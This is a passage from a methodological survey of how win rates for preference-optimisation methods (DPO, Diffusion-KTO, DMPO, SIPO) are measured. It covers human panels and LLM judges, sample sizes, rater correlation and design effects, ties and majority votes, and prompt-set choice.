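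In this example, A and B get different results against the reference on only four prompts. On the other 96, both beat it or both lose to it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice, using automatic judges and 22 language models that took turns as the fixed opponent. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the others ranked. Mid-strength models made the best opponents, but even with the most informative one, about 39% of comparisons did not distinguish the two models being compared.

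Judges can also have circular preferences, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found circular preferences in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements on about 4% of prompts when the three models being compared differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. Two methods that start from the same model and train on the same data are likely to produce models that are close in strength.

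Xu and colleagues found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among 20 models when they averaged results over all prompts, provided that the judge saw each pair in both orders. Bradley–Terry predictions could still be off by a few percentage points. In one case, the predicted win rate was 68% and the win rate from the judge's verdicts was 72%.

The order of two methods can still reverse without a circle. In the invented example, B beats A and both beat the reference, so there is no circle. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent, and only a fifth of the models kept the same place in every ranking. Both studies used automatic judges, so the rates for human raters may differ, but the problem in the invented example does not depend on who judges.

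### When a fixed opponent is worth using

The main argument for a shared reference is that it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair among $M$ methods takes $M(M-1)/2$ match-ups, while comparing each method with a reference takes $M$. For Don-Yehiya and colleagues, these come to 173,250 and 16,500 verdicts per judge. A reference also saves comparisons in a paper like Rafailov and colleagues', which tests several methods at several temperatures. Six methods at five temperatures make 30 combinations, so each prompt would need 30 comparisons with a reference, or 435 to cover every pair.

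A fixed opponent also lets later researchers add a method without repeating the old comparisons, as long as they use the same prompts and the same judge. This advantage is greater with automatic judges, because a panel of human raters is hard to reassemble. It also shrinks as models improve. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* warns that baselines become outdated quickly, and that an image may win only because its opponent is weak.

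The saving disappears when there are only a few methods. Three methods need three comparisons per prompt either way, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing every pair. If a new method has an obvious rival, they recommend comparing the two directly. Rafailov and colleagues did compare DPO directly with its obvious rival, PPO, using human volunteers as well as GPT-4. That comparison is stronger evidence for their claim that DPO at least equals PPO on summaries than the gap between 61% and 57%.

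## Votes by small panels of raters

When a panel votes directly between two methods, the estimated win rate does not depend on a reference answer or on which examples an author chose to show. Many small errors can still affect the estimate, and most rules for running a vote are meant to prevent one of them.

### Running a vote

Researchers start by drawing prompts at random from a fixed set, which prevents hand-picking. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) drew 100 prompts from a public benchmark. They took 25 each from animation, concept art, painting and photography so that no style could dominate by chance. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, learns from single images marked as liked or disliked instead of from pairs.

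Both methods then generate one output for each prompt, because a second attempt would let researchers choose between seeds. If one model's pictures are made with 50 denoising steps and another's with 20, raters may be judging the number of steps. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 50 steps and the same guidance strength, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, for every model. Some researchers instead run each method at its own best settings, as a user probably would. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO at temperature 0.25 with PPO at temperature 0. This is fair if researchers search as hard for the rival's best setting as for their own, and Rafailov and colleagues had tried both methods across the same range.

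Raters should not know which method produced which output. A rater who knows which output came from the new method may expect it to be better, and a friend of the authors may want it to be. Small leaks of this information are easy to overlook. For example, Rafailov and colleagues reproduce a survey page whose heading includes a string of letters that decodes from base64 to text beginning "dpo_temp0". This probably did no harm, because it did not reveal which summary was DPO's.

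Researchers also need to shuffle which method appears on the left. Suppose a rater cannot decide in 20% of comparisons and always picks the left-hand image in those. In the other 80%, the rater prefers method A 60% of the time. A then gets 68% of the votes if it is always on the left, but only 48% if it is always on the right, which makes it look like the weaker method. Shuffling gives A 58% on average, so the rater's habit no longer changes the winner, although it still pulls the result towards 50%.

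What a win means depends on the question raters are asked. The Diffusion-KTO study asked "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?", which let raters weigh good looks against accuracy as they liked. In their study of DMPO, the method they propose, Li, Xu and colleagues asked three questions about each pair: which image the rater preferred given the prompt, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which matched the text better. If a method wins overall and on appeal but loses on matching the text, its overall lead comes from more appealing images.

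A tie option lets raters say when they cannot tell two outputs apart, but it also lets them skip hard decisions. Without it, they have to guess on close pairs, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. The Diffusion-KTO raters had to choose one of the two images. Rafailov and colleagues offered an "I can't tell" button but asked raters to avoid it where possible, and only about 1% of judgements were ties.

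With 250 judgements, a study can have one rater judge each of 250 pairs, which covers more prompts, or two raters judge each of 125 pairs, which shows how often raters agree. Spreading the judgements over many people also matters, because otherwise one rater with unusual taste could decide the result.

The win rate also depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose three people judge every pair, and each independently prefers A's output with probability 60%. Counting individual votes gives A a win rate of about 60%. Counting a pair as a win when at least two of the three prefer A gives about 65%, because taking the majority vote enlarges a lead. Both counts are legitimate, but a reader comparing 60% in one paper with 65% in another needs to know which count each paper used.

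### Eleven volunteers

Rafailov and colleagues held three votes on summaries of Reddit posts. These compared PPO at temperature 0 with DPO, with the model that DPO and PPO both started from, and with PPO at temperature 1. They wanted to compare it with models of varying quality because they were also testing GPT-4 as a judge. They recruited 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors with a background in science or engineering, mostly computer science. Each volunteer was to compare 25 pairs of summaries.

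Judging by the figures in the appendix, eleven of the study's 25 volunteers produced the 58% preference for DPO over PPO. Rafailov and colleagues drew 150 pairs at random for this comparison and assigned two people to each. That makes 300 judgements, or 25 each for twelve volunteers. One of the twelve did not respond, which left 275 judgements from eleven people. The same division gives eight volunteers for PPO at temperature 1 and five for the starting model, where each pair had only one judge. The total is 24, which is consistent with the appendix's statement that one of the 25 volunteers finished too late for the analysis.

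After dropping three ties, Rafailov and colleagues had 272 judgements, and DPO won 58% of them, or about 158 to 114. If the missing volunteer had chosen PPO all 25 times, DPO would still have won 53%. Even if one of the eleven volunteers had chosen DPO every time, the other ten would have preferred it 54% of the time. Neither calculation rules out luck in which pairs and people were included. The 272 judgements also cover only 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged twice.

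The survey page in the appendix shows two summaries of a post in which someone complains about a boyfriend's room full of action figures, Lego and video games. One summary gives his age as 30, but the post as shown doesn't mention his age. The model may have taken it from the post's title, which was part of its input but does not appear on the survey page. A volunteer could not have known whether the age was correct or invented. Volunteers were asked only which summary better covered the most important points, so they also had to decide for themselves how much an invented detail should count.

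Rafailov and colleagues say they shuffled the order of the summaries when GPT-4 was the judge, but their description of the human survey does not mention shuffling. They may well have done it there too. However, a rater's tendency to favour one position can move a win rate by several points, so researchers who report a 58% result should state whether they shuffled the order.

### GPT-4 as a substitute for the volunteers

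Most of the win rates in the DPO paper come from GPT-4, so Rafailov and colleagues used the human votes to check whether its judgments could replace people's. They tested GPT-4 with a simple prompt, which used the same wording as the volunteers' survey, and a concise prompt, which added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "precise and concise". They tried the concise prompt because GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did with the simple prompt.

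The table shows how often each opponent beat PPO at temperature 0:

| Opponent | Volunteers | Judgements | People | GPT-4, simple question | GPT-4, concise question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Starting model | 5 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 8 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

Whether DPO or PPO won therefore depended on the wording of the question put to GPT-4. Oddly, GPT-4's judgements of DPO were closer to the volunteers' when it answered a different question from theirs.

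Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise version for their main results on summaries because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. This was sensible, but it weakens the human votes as a check on that version. They had already used those votes to select it and had no fresh ones to test it with. The problem is limited because they chose between only two versions.

The main argument for using GPT-4 as a judge is that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the DPO pairs, two volunteers gave the same verdict 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 matched a volunteer's verdict 70% of the time with the simple question and 67% with the concise one. Although agreement was slightly higher with the simple question, GPT-4's win rate differed from the human win rate by 11 points with that question and by only 4 with the concise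 one.

The two results are compatible because disagreements can cancel out. With the simple question, GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 30 of every 100 judgements. To produce an 11-point gap, the volunteers must have chosen DPO in about 20 of those 30 and PPO in about 10. With the concise question they disagreed on 33, but the split was about 18 to 15. A judge whose errors go both ways can still give a good estimate of a win rate. A high rate of agreement does not show whether the errors cancel out, and if they mostly favour one method, collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not help.

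In all three match-ups, and with both versions of the question, GPT-4 gave PPO at temperature 0 more wins than the volunteers did. The gap reached 16 points for the starting model. This bias worked against DPO, so it did not help Rafailov and colleagues' case. GPT-4 also ranked the three opponents in the same order as the volunteers did. Its judgements were reliable enough to show that PPO gets much worse at temperature 1, but not to settle a close contest between DPO and PPO.

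The DPO paper checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human volunteers only on summaries of Reddit posts, so its dialogue results depend on a judge that nobody had compared with people on that task. A researcher who uses a newer model as judge would have to repeat the check, because GPT-4's agreement with people in 2023 is weak evidence about a different model given a different question.

### When automatic scorers disagree

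Image researchers have several automatic scorers to choose from, and these can disagree about which method is better. In the Diffusion-KTO study, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues compared their method with Diffusion-DPO on the full set of test prompts from which they later drew the 100 for their human vote. These are Diffusion-KTO's win rates according to five scorers:

| Scorer | What it predicts or measures | Diffusion-KTO's win rate |
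|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference, given the prompt | 66.3% |
| LAION aesthetics classifier | Aesthetic rating | 63.9% |
| PickScore | Human preference, given the prompt | 60.3% |
| HPS v2 | Human preference, given the prompt | 48.9% |
| CLIP | Match between image and text | 47.3% |

ImageReward and HPS v2 are both trained to predict human preferences, but Diffusion-KTO wins clearly on one and loses narrowly on the other. An author who used only one of them could honestly have reported either a win or a loss.

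Part of the disagreement may come from the procedure. Each method generated five images per prompt. Each scorer ranked each method's five images and compared the two middle-ranked ones, so two scorers could be comparing different images.

Mixed scores can also be summarised too generously. The paper's discussion says Diffusion-KTO "significantly outperforms" Diffusion-DPO on scorers that include HPS v2. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts under discussion, its win rate by HPS v2 was 51.6%, with a margin of error of about two points.

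Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time, which is higher than any of the five scorers' figures. They preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the starting model's 75% of the time, and to those of a model trained simply to imitate preferred images 72% of the time. But the study collected only 300 responses across the three comparisons, so if they were evenly split, each percentage reflects the choices of at most about 100 people. The vote supports the claim that Diffusion-KTO beats Diffusion-DPO on these prompts, but it is too small to show that ImageReward is generally a better judge than HPS v2.

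Scorers can also conflict because they measure different things. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) leaves the image model unchanged and adjusts how it removes noise, so that it needs fewer steps. With six steps and one common way of computing them, this method had the best HPS v2 and aesthetic scores of the four compared. But it came third on FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, with 13.54 against 12.33 for the best (lower is better). Kim and colleagues explain that their method aims for images that look good, which need not resemble the average of real ones.

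That explanation is plausible, particularly since Kirstain and colleagues found that FID tended to favour images people liked less, but it assumes that people would prefer the new images. The training data cannot settle this, because the sampler generated the "preferred" images itself, using twice as many steps, and no person chose them. Asking people to compare the finished images is the most direct way to find out whether they look better.

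### What papers report about their votes

Readers can assess a vote only if the paper describes how it was run, and papers on image generation have often done this poorly. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* reviewed 37 papers and found human evaluations in 20. Of those 20, only four stated how many ratings each sample received, and none reported how often raters agreed. The reviewed papers predate most preference-optimisation methods for images.

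More recent studies give more detail, though they leave out different things. One of them is Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, who tested a method for making Diffusion-DPO training more stable and asked people to judge videos. Four designs look like this:

| Study | Prompts | Raters | Judgements | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues on DPO against PPO | 150 | 11 volunteers | 272 | Chose one of two summaries, or "can't tell" |
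| Li and colleagues on Diffusion-KTO | 100 | Paid crowd workers | 300, over three opponents | Chose one of two images |
| Li and colleagues on DMPO | 100 | Two to three per pair | 1,500, over five opponents | Answered three questions about two images |
| Yang and colleagues on SIPO | 200 | 12 people aged 21 to 25 | Several raters' verdicts, combined | Ranked four videos, or compared two |

All four studies hid the names of the methods, but none reports both confidence intervals and agreement between raters. In the Diffusion-KTO study, Li and colleagues also state that they shuffled the left and right positions, and they report 95% confidence intervals, which show how far sampling error could plausibly have moved each result. They do not say how many workers took part or how often they agreed. Rafailov and colleagues report agreement but no intervals.

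In the DMPO study, Li and colleagues report that 100 prompts gave 500 pairs, but their appendix lists only four rival models, which would give 400. The fifth model is almost certainly the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the main text includes in the vote.

The number of judgements is harder to explain. For 500 pairs, 1,500 judgements is exactly three per pair, but according to the appendix each pair had two or three raters. If 100 pairs had only two, the total would be 1,400. Counting answers to the three questions separately does not explain the total either, because even two raters per pair would then give 3,000. Perhaps Li and colleagues planned three raters per pair and some did not finish, or perhaps "2 to 3" is loose wording. The discrepancy is unlikely to change which method won, but it leaves readers unsure how precise the win rates are.

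Li and colleagues say they aggregated preferences across all comparisons, which sounds like a count of individual votes. If they had instead taken the majority for each pair, the same votes would probably have produced larger leads, and pairs with two raters could have ended in a draw.

Yang and colleagues describe the raters' task in two different ways. According to the main text, raters ranked videos from four models: SIPO, a simpler version of it, Diffusion-DPO and the original video model. According to the appendix, they compared two models at a time. The headline result is that SIPO took 67% of first places, which is not a win rate against any one opponent. Four equally good models would each take 25%. If raters did rank all four, SIPO's win rate against each opponent would be at least 67%, because a video in first place has beaten the other three.

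Yang and colleagues followed several of the rules well in the SIPO study. They used the same generation settings for the models they compared, say that nobody hand-picked the outputs, and recruited raters who had not helped develop the models. A more serious uncertainty concerns the opponent, Diffusion-DPO, which they had trained on the same video model for 500 steps and for 1,000 steps. On an automatic benchmark, the original model scored 80.91, the 500-step checkpoint 81.16 and the 1,000-step checkpoint 67.28.

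The main text's account of the vote does not specify which of these checkpoints made the Diffusion-DPO videos. If it was the later one, raters were comparing SIPO with a model whose training had already collapsed. Their preference for SIPO would then support the claim that it is more stable over long training, but not that it makes better videos than Diffusion-DPO stopped before its training collapses. Hiding names and shuffling sides cannot correct for a weak baseline, because raters judge only the videos they see.

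## How many judgements a claim of superiority needs

Chance alone can give one method a sizeable lead. If two methods are equally good and raters make 100 independent judgements, one method will lead by 55 to 45 or more over a third of the time. The number of judgements needed to distinguish a real difference from a chance lead depends on the size of the difference and on how independent the judgements are.

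### The sample-size rule

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula based on the preference margin $\delta$, the distance of the true win rate from 50%. With $n$ independent judgements, the observed win rate typically differs from the true one by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, its standard error. At the usual 5% level, a win is statistically significant if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, because two equally good methods would produce a gap that wide only 5% of the time.

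If the true win rate lay exactly on that threshold, the study would cross it only half the time. For 90% statistical power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors further out:

$$\delta=(1.96+1.28)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\,\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

In Lee's worked example, a win rate of 56% has a margin of 0.06 and needs 731 judgements. DPO's 58% against PPO would need 411. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement:

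| True win rate | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 58% | 411 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

The same formula also gives the smallest true win rate that a vote of a given size can reliably detect. With 30 judgements, the true win rate must be at least about 80%, and with 100 it must be at least about 66%. The DPO vote had 272 judgements, enough to detect about 60%. If DPO's true win rate was 58%, a vote of that size had roughly a 75% chance of reaching significance. In the same study's vote on PPO at temperature 1, PPO won 17% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 50% takes about 24 judgements, and the study collected 199.

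Significant results from small votes also exaggerate the difference between methods. If the true win rate is 56%, a vote with 100 judgements will reach significance only about one time in five. Significance requires an observed win rate of about 60% or more, so every significant result that favours the better method overstates its lead.

Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 judgements and putting its win rate into the formula, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. The 56% in Lee's example comes from a pilot of 50 judgements, and its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The study might therefore need 66 judgements, or there might be no difference to find. It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest win rate that would matter and plan for that.

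### How common near ties are

Lee calls a comparison a near tie if its win rate is within ten percentage points of 50%, and counts the near ties in three collections of human votes. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers; BigCodeArena, a similar site for code, where voters can run the programs; and Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between images.

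| Collection | What counts as one comparison | Near ties | Median margin among near ties | Judgements needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two models, over many prompts | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 7.2 points | About 510 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Two models on one prompt | 710 of 5,016 (14.2%) | 4.5 points | About 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | Two models, over many prompts | 27 of 66 (41%) | 4.9 points | About 1,100 |

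The last column applies the formula to the median margin. Lee's own figures for images and code are somewhat higher.

The image and code counts are rough because they include comparisons with as few as ten judgements. With only ten judgements, two equally good models would fall outside the near-tie range about a third of the time. Each chat comparison had at least 200 judgements.

Most of the chat comparisons were easy to settle. Their median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgements to detect. But they often involved models from different developers and generations. Two methods that train the same starting model on the same data will probably produce closer results, so near ties are likely to be more common in papers on preference optimisation than on a public leaderboard.

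### An interval for DPO's 58%

The DPO study's published figures are enough to calculate a 95% interval for the win rate, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value. For a win rate of 58% over 272 independent judgements, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.58\times0.42/272}$, or 3.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 52% to 64%.

However, the judgements were not independent, because two volunteers judged most of the pairs. When one summary is clearly better, both volunteers will tend to choose it, so the second judgement partly repeats the first. If each volunteer chose DPO 58% of the time regardless of the pair, they would agree 51% of the time. They actually agreed 65% of the time, which implies a correlation between their judgements of $(0.65-0.51)/(1-0.51)$, or about 0.28.

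The standard correction is the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to scale up the required sample:

$$D = 1+(\bar m-1)\,\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average number of judgements in a cluster, such as all those on one pair or by one rater, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements in the same cluster. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information. For pairs judged twice, $D$ is 1.28, so the 272 judgements have an effective sample size of about 212, and the interval widens to about 51% to 65%.

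Judgements by the same volunteer may also be correlated, because someone who dislikes long summaries will apply that taste to all 25 pairs. The DPO study doesn't report results for each volunteer, so any value for this correlation is an assumption. A value of 0.05 would mean that the volunteers' rates of choosing DPO had a standard deviation of about 11 points, with most of them between 47% and 69%. Since each volunteer made about 25 judgements, that would add about 24 × 0.05, or 1.2, to the design effect.

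| What the calculation allows for | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for DPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all judgements independent | 1.00 | 272 | 52% to 64% |
| Two volunteers judging the same pair | 1.28 | 212 | 51% to 65% |
| The same, plus an assumed correlation of 0.05 within each volunteer | 2.47 | 110 | 49% to 67% |

Whether DPO's lead is significant therefore depends on the unreported correlation among each volunteer's votes. A correlation of about 0.025 would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to 50%. The votes give much better support to the weaker claim that DPO is not noticeably worse than PPO, since even the widest interval leaves little room for a noticeable PPO advantage. The DPO paper's conclusion is only that DPO performs "similarly or better".

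More judgements from the same eleven volunteers might not have settled the question. However many pairs they read, $R$ raters cannot provide more information than $R/\rho$ independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.05, eleven raters can never be worth more than 220, about half of the 411 needed to detect a 58% win rate reliably. If every judgement is on a different pair, the requirement looks like this:

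| Judgements per rater | Total judgements needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 411 |
| 5 | 493 | 99 |
| 25 | 904 | 37 |
| 100 | 2,445 | 25 |

It is therefore usually better to recruit more people than to give the same people more work. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes evaluations in which about 65 annotators together judged 800 pairs of answers. If they shared the work evenly and the correlation was also 0.05, those judgements would be worth about 510 independent ones.

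### Public arenas and small panels

Lee found that allowing for correlation between judgements on the same prompt left the standard errors in the Chatbot Arena data essentially unchanged. But in the comparisons Lee checked, only one prompt had two judgements for the same pair of models, so there was hardly any opportunity for correlation to appear. Lee also did not test whether judgements by the same rater were correlated.

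Rater correlation probably matters less on a public website, where one visitor usually casts a small share of the votes. In a panel, a few people supply all the judgements, so each person's taste affects a large part of the result.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The pairs were split evenly among three match-ups between models. The students answered six questions about every pair, including which story was more engaging and which they preferred overall. This gave 140 judgements for each of the 18 combinations of match-up and question.

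The study analysed each combination with a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much the votes vary from pair to pair and from rater to rater:

$$\log\frac{P_{ia}}{1-P_{ia}}=\beta_0+u_i+v_a$$

$P_{ia}$ is the probability that rater $a$ prefers the reasoning model's story in pair $i$. The constant $\beta_0$ is the general preference, $u_i$ shifts it for pairs in which one story is clearly better, and $v_a$ shifts it for raters who tend to favour one model. The variance between raters exceeded the variance between pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations, so a vote usually depended more on the rater than on the stories. One student preferred the reasoning model's story overall in 80% of pairs, and another in 37%.

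The correlation within each student's overall preferences was about 0.05 in one match-up and 0.1 or slightly more in the other two, when converted approximately to the scale used for the DPO interval. The 0.05 assumed for the DPO volunteers is therefore not extreme, although taste in stories may be more personal than a judgement about which summary covers the main points. Estimates from seven people are also imprecise.

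Taking raters into account changed the study's conclusions. When GPT-5 chose how long to reason, the students preferred its stories to those of the older GPT-4o in 60% of 140 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the interval would run from 52% to 68%, which suggests a real lead. The mixed model, which accounts for raters, gave an interval of 43% to 78%, which includes 50% and so doesn't establish a lead.

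A cluster bootstrap handles the problem without assuming a particular statistical model. For raters, a researcher draws raters at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and keeps all the judgements of each one drawn. The researcher then recalculates the win rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for pairs. In the story study, ten of the 18 intervals excluded 50% when the researchers resampled pairs, but only five did when they resampled raters, the same number as with the mixed model.

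In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using ratings of toxic comments in which the same people had rated batches of 20. When the simulation ignored who had made each rating, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference on most measures. As the design effect predicts, more ratings were needed when the simulation kept each batch and its raters together; some measures needed 1,000 and others 2,500. The fivefold increase is approximate because they tested only a few sample sizes, and the task was rating single comments instead of choosing between outputs.

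Some papers resample prompts but not raters. Maduabuchi (2026), in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer*, collected three judgements on each of 200 prompts and reports that a new image model was preferred to a mixture of two rivals in 56.8% of the 600 judgements. The protocol specifies three raters per pair but not the total number of raters. If 600 people each made one judgement, treating the judgements as independent gives an interval of about 53% to 61%. If the same three people judged every pair, and the correlation between judgements by the same person was 0.05, the interval would be about 44% to 70%. Resampling prompts cannot reveal this difference, because the same raters remain in every resample.

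*Video2World* (2026), which compares coding agents that build interactive scenes from videos, also resamples only the source videos. But it accurately describes its intervals as applying to "this rater group". Such intervals can show whether the same people would prefer a method on new material, but not whether other people would.

A larger sample or a wider interval does not correct a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes this bias from correlation, which makes an average less precise. A shift that affects many raters in the same direction moves the average itself and can remain however many judgements are pooled.

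### Majority votes, ties and repeated tests

The more raters judge each pair, the more a majority vote enlarges a lead. A 60% preference among individual raters becomes 68% with five independent raters per pair and 75% with eleven. Adding raters to each pair could therefore raise a paper's headline percentage without any change in the models.

The larger percentage does not mean stronger evidence. Suppose five independent raters judge each of 100 pairs. A's 60% of the 500 individual votes would be about 4.5 standard errors above 50%, while its 68% of the 100 majority verdicts would be only 3.7 above. Taking the majority discards the difference between a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one. *Video2World* avoids this by fitting its ratings to all 243 individual judgements. This matters because its three raters agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons.

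How a paper counts ties matters most when they are common. If raters prefer A in 12% of comparisons, prefer B in 8% and see no difference in 80%, A's win rate is 60% if the paper leaves out ties and 52% if it counts each tie as half a win, as *Command A* does. A method that raters prefer in 60% of comparisons with no ties would also have a 60% win rate. Leaving out ties is a reasonable way to test whether A has any advantage, but a reader also needs the tie rate to know how often anyone would notice it.

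Ties also increase the number of comparisons a study needs, because the formula covers only judgements that favour one side. In this example, getting the 263 judgements needed to detect a 60% win rate would take about 1,300 comparisons. Tie rates are usually lower in practice, but they are highest when the models are closest. Lee found a median of 11.4% across the Chatbot Arena comparisons and 21.1% among near ties. At 21.1%, collecting 411 usable judgements takes about 520 comparisons. Removing the tie option would not solve the problem. The story study used forced choices and warns that they may have turned indifference into apparent preference.

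The third problem is testing many things and reporting whichever ones succeed. Raters in the DMPO study answered three questions about images from each of five opponents, which allows 15 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false win for either side at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%. The chance of at least one in favour of the new method would be 32%. But the tests overlap, because the same raters answer all three questions about the same images, and this usually makes the chance lower than 54%, though still well above 5%.

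A simple correction for multiple tests is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, this raises the number of judgements needed to detect a true win rate of 58% by about 70%, from 411 to 695. Choosing one main comparison before the vote avoids the problem for that comparison without requiring more judgements. The story study did not adjust its 18 intervals. About one would be expected to exclude 50% by chance, so the five that did are more convincing as a group than individually.

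### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A comparison may show no significant difference only because it had too few judgements. With 100 judgements and a true win rate of 58%, the result is not significant about two thirds of the time. Lee therefore recommends describing such a comparison as underpowered, meaning that it had little chance of detecting a difference of that size.

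In the story study, GPT-5's share of overall preferences rose by only 2.9 points when it reasoned for about 1.5 times as long, and the researchers took this to suggest that reasoning length matters little to readers. But they acknowledge that, by their own calculation, the smallest difference between two match-ups that the study could detect with 80% power was about 18 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no effect and an effect that readers would easily notice.

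Comparing two win rates takes more data than comparing one with 50%, because both are uncertain. The same study could detect a margin of about 13 points in a single match-up, compared with 18 points for the difference between two win rates.

To support a claim that two methods are equally good, researchers need to decide how large a difference they would still consider negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the win rate lies within that range. If they count any win rate between 47% and 53% as a practical tie, they would need about 3,600 independent judgements for a 90% chance of getting a 95% interval inside those limits, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

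## How the choice of prompts shapes the result

Enough judgements can settle which of two methods raters prefer on a particular set of prompts. Raters might prefer the other method on a different set, and more judgements on the first set would not reveal this.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports a comparison in which the winner changed with the prompts. The paper introduced Parti, an image model from Google, and compared it with, among other opponents, a search program that picked the closest match from Parti's training images. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. On 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the retrieved image won on realism 54.8% of the time. On PartiPrompts, a harder set that Parti's developers put together, Parti's image won on realism 63.2% of the time.

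PartiPrompts includes requests such as "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave", which few existing images would match. The retrieved images came from the same collection in both tests, so they had probably not become less realistic. Raters may have marked them down on realism because they did not match the prompt. Parti's share on match to the prompt rose from 55.2% to 75.9%.

### When the mix of prompts changes

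Suppose raters prefer method A to method B in 70% of comparisons on portraits and in 45% on everything else. If portraits make up a share $s$ of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

$$W = 0.70\,s + 0.45\,(1-s) = 0.45 + 0.25\,s$$

The two methods tie when 20% of the prompts are portraits. A wins 47.5% of comparisons when the share is 10% and 55% when it is 40%, so the choice of prompts can make A look like the weaker or the stronger method even though the models and the raters' tastes stay the same.

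The mix of prompts can change which of two models comes out ahead. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic scorer, HPS v2, to compare models on prompts in four styles. CogView2 beat Latent Diffusion on animation (26.50 to 25.73), concept art and painting, but lost on photographs (26.44 to 26.97). CogView2 is ahead when the four styles are weighted equally, and would stay ahead until photographs made up about two thirds of the prompts. The two models tied at 26.17 on a separate prompt set, DrawBench. Human raters might score these models differently, but *Imagen 3* (2024) also found that human preferences shifted with the prompt set. When it compared its model with Midjourney v6 on visual appeal, Midjourney was barely ahead on one set of prompts and well ahead on another.

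### Who writes the prompts

Most comparisons draw on a few well-known sets:

| Prompt set | Who wrote the prompts | What they stress | Link to preference data used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts | Researchers, with about 7% taken from other papers | Many subjects and levels of difficulty | Separate |
| DrawBench | Researchers | Weak points of image models, such as counting | Separate |
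| HPDv2 | Users of image generators, edited by ChatGPT, plus COCO captions | Animation, concept art, painting and photographs | Same sources as HPDv2's preference pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a public web application | Whatever users wanted, often art | Same application |
| Reddit TL;DR | Reddit users | Posts to be summarised, often about personal problems | Same forum |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People paid to talk to a model | Requests for help, and attempts to provoke harmful replies | Same collection |
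| MT-Bench | Researchers | Structured tasks with explicit marking criteria | Usually separate |

DrawBench, introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), has about 200 prompts in 11 categories. That is few enough for people to judge them all, but Wu and colleagues consider it too few for stable results. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023) used only the 104 prompts in the six categories relevant to the skills it studied. This is a legitimate way to choose prompts because it does not depend on which model wins, but the result applies only to prompts of those kinds.

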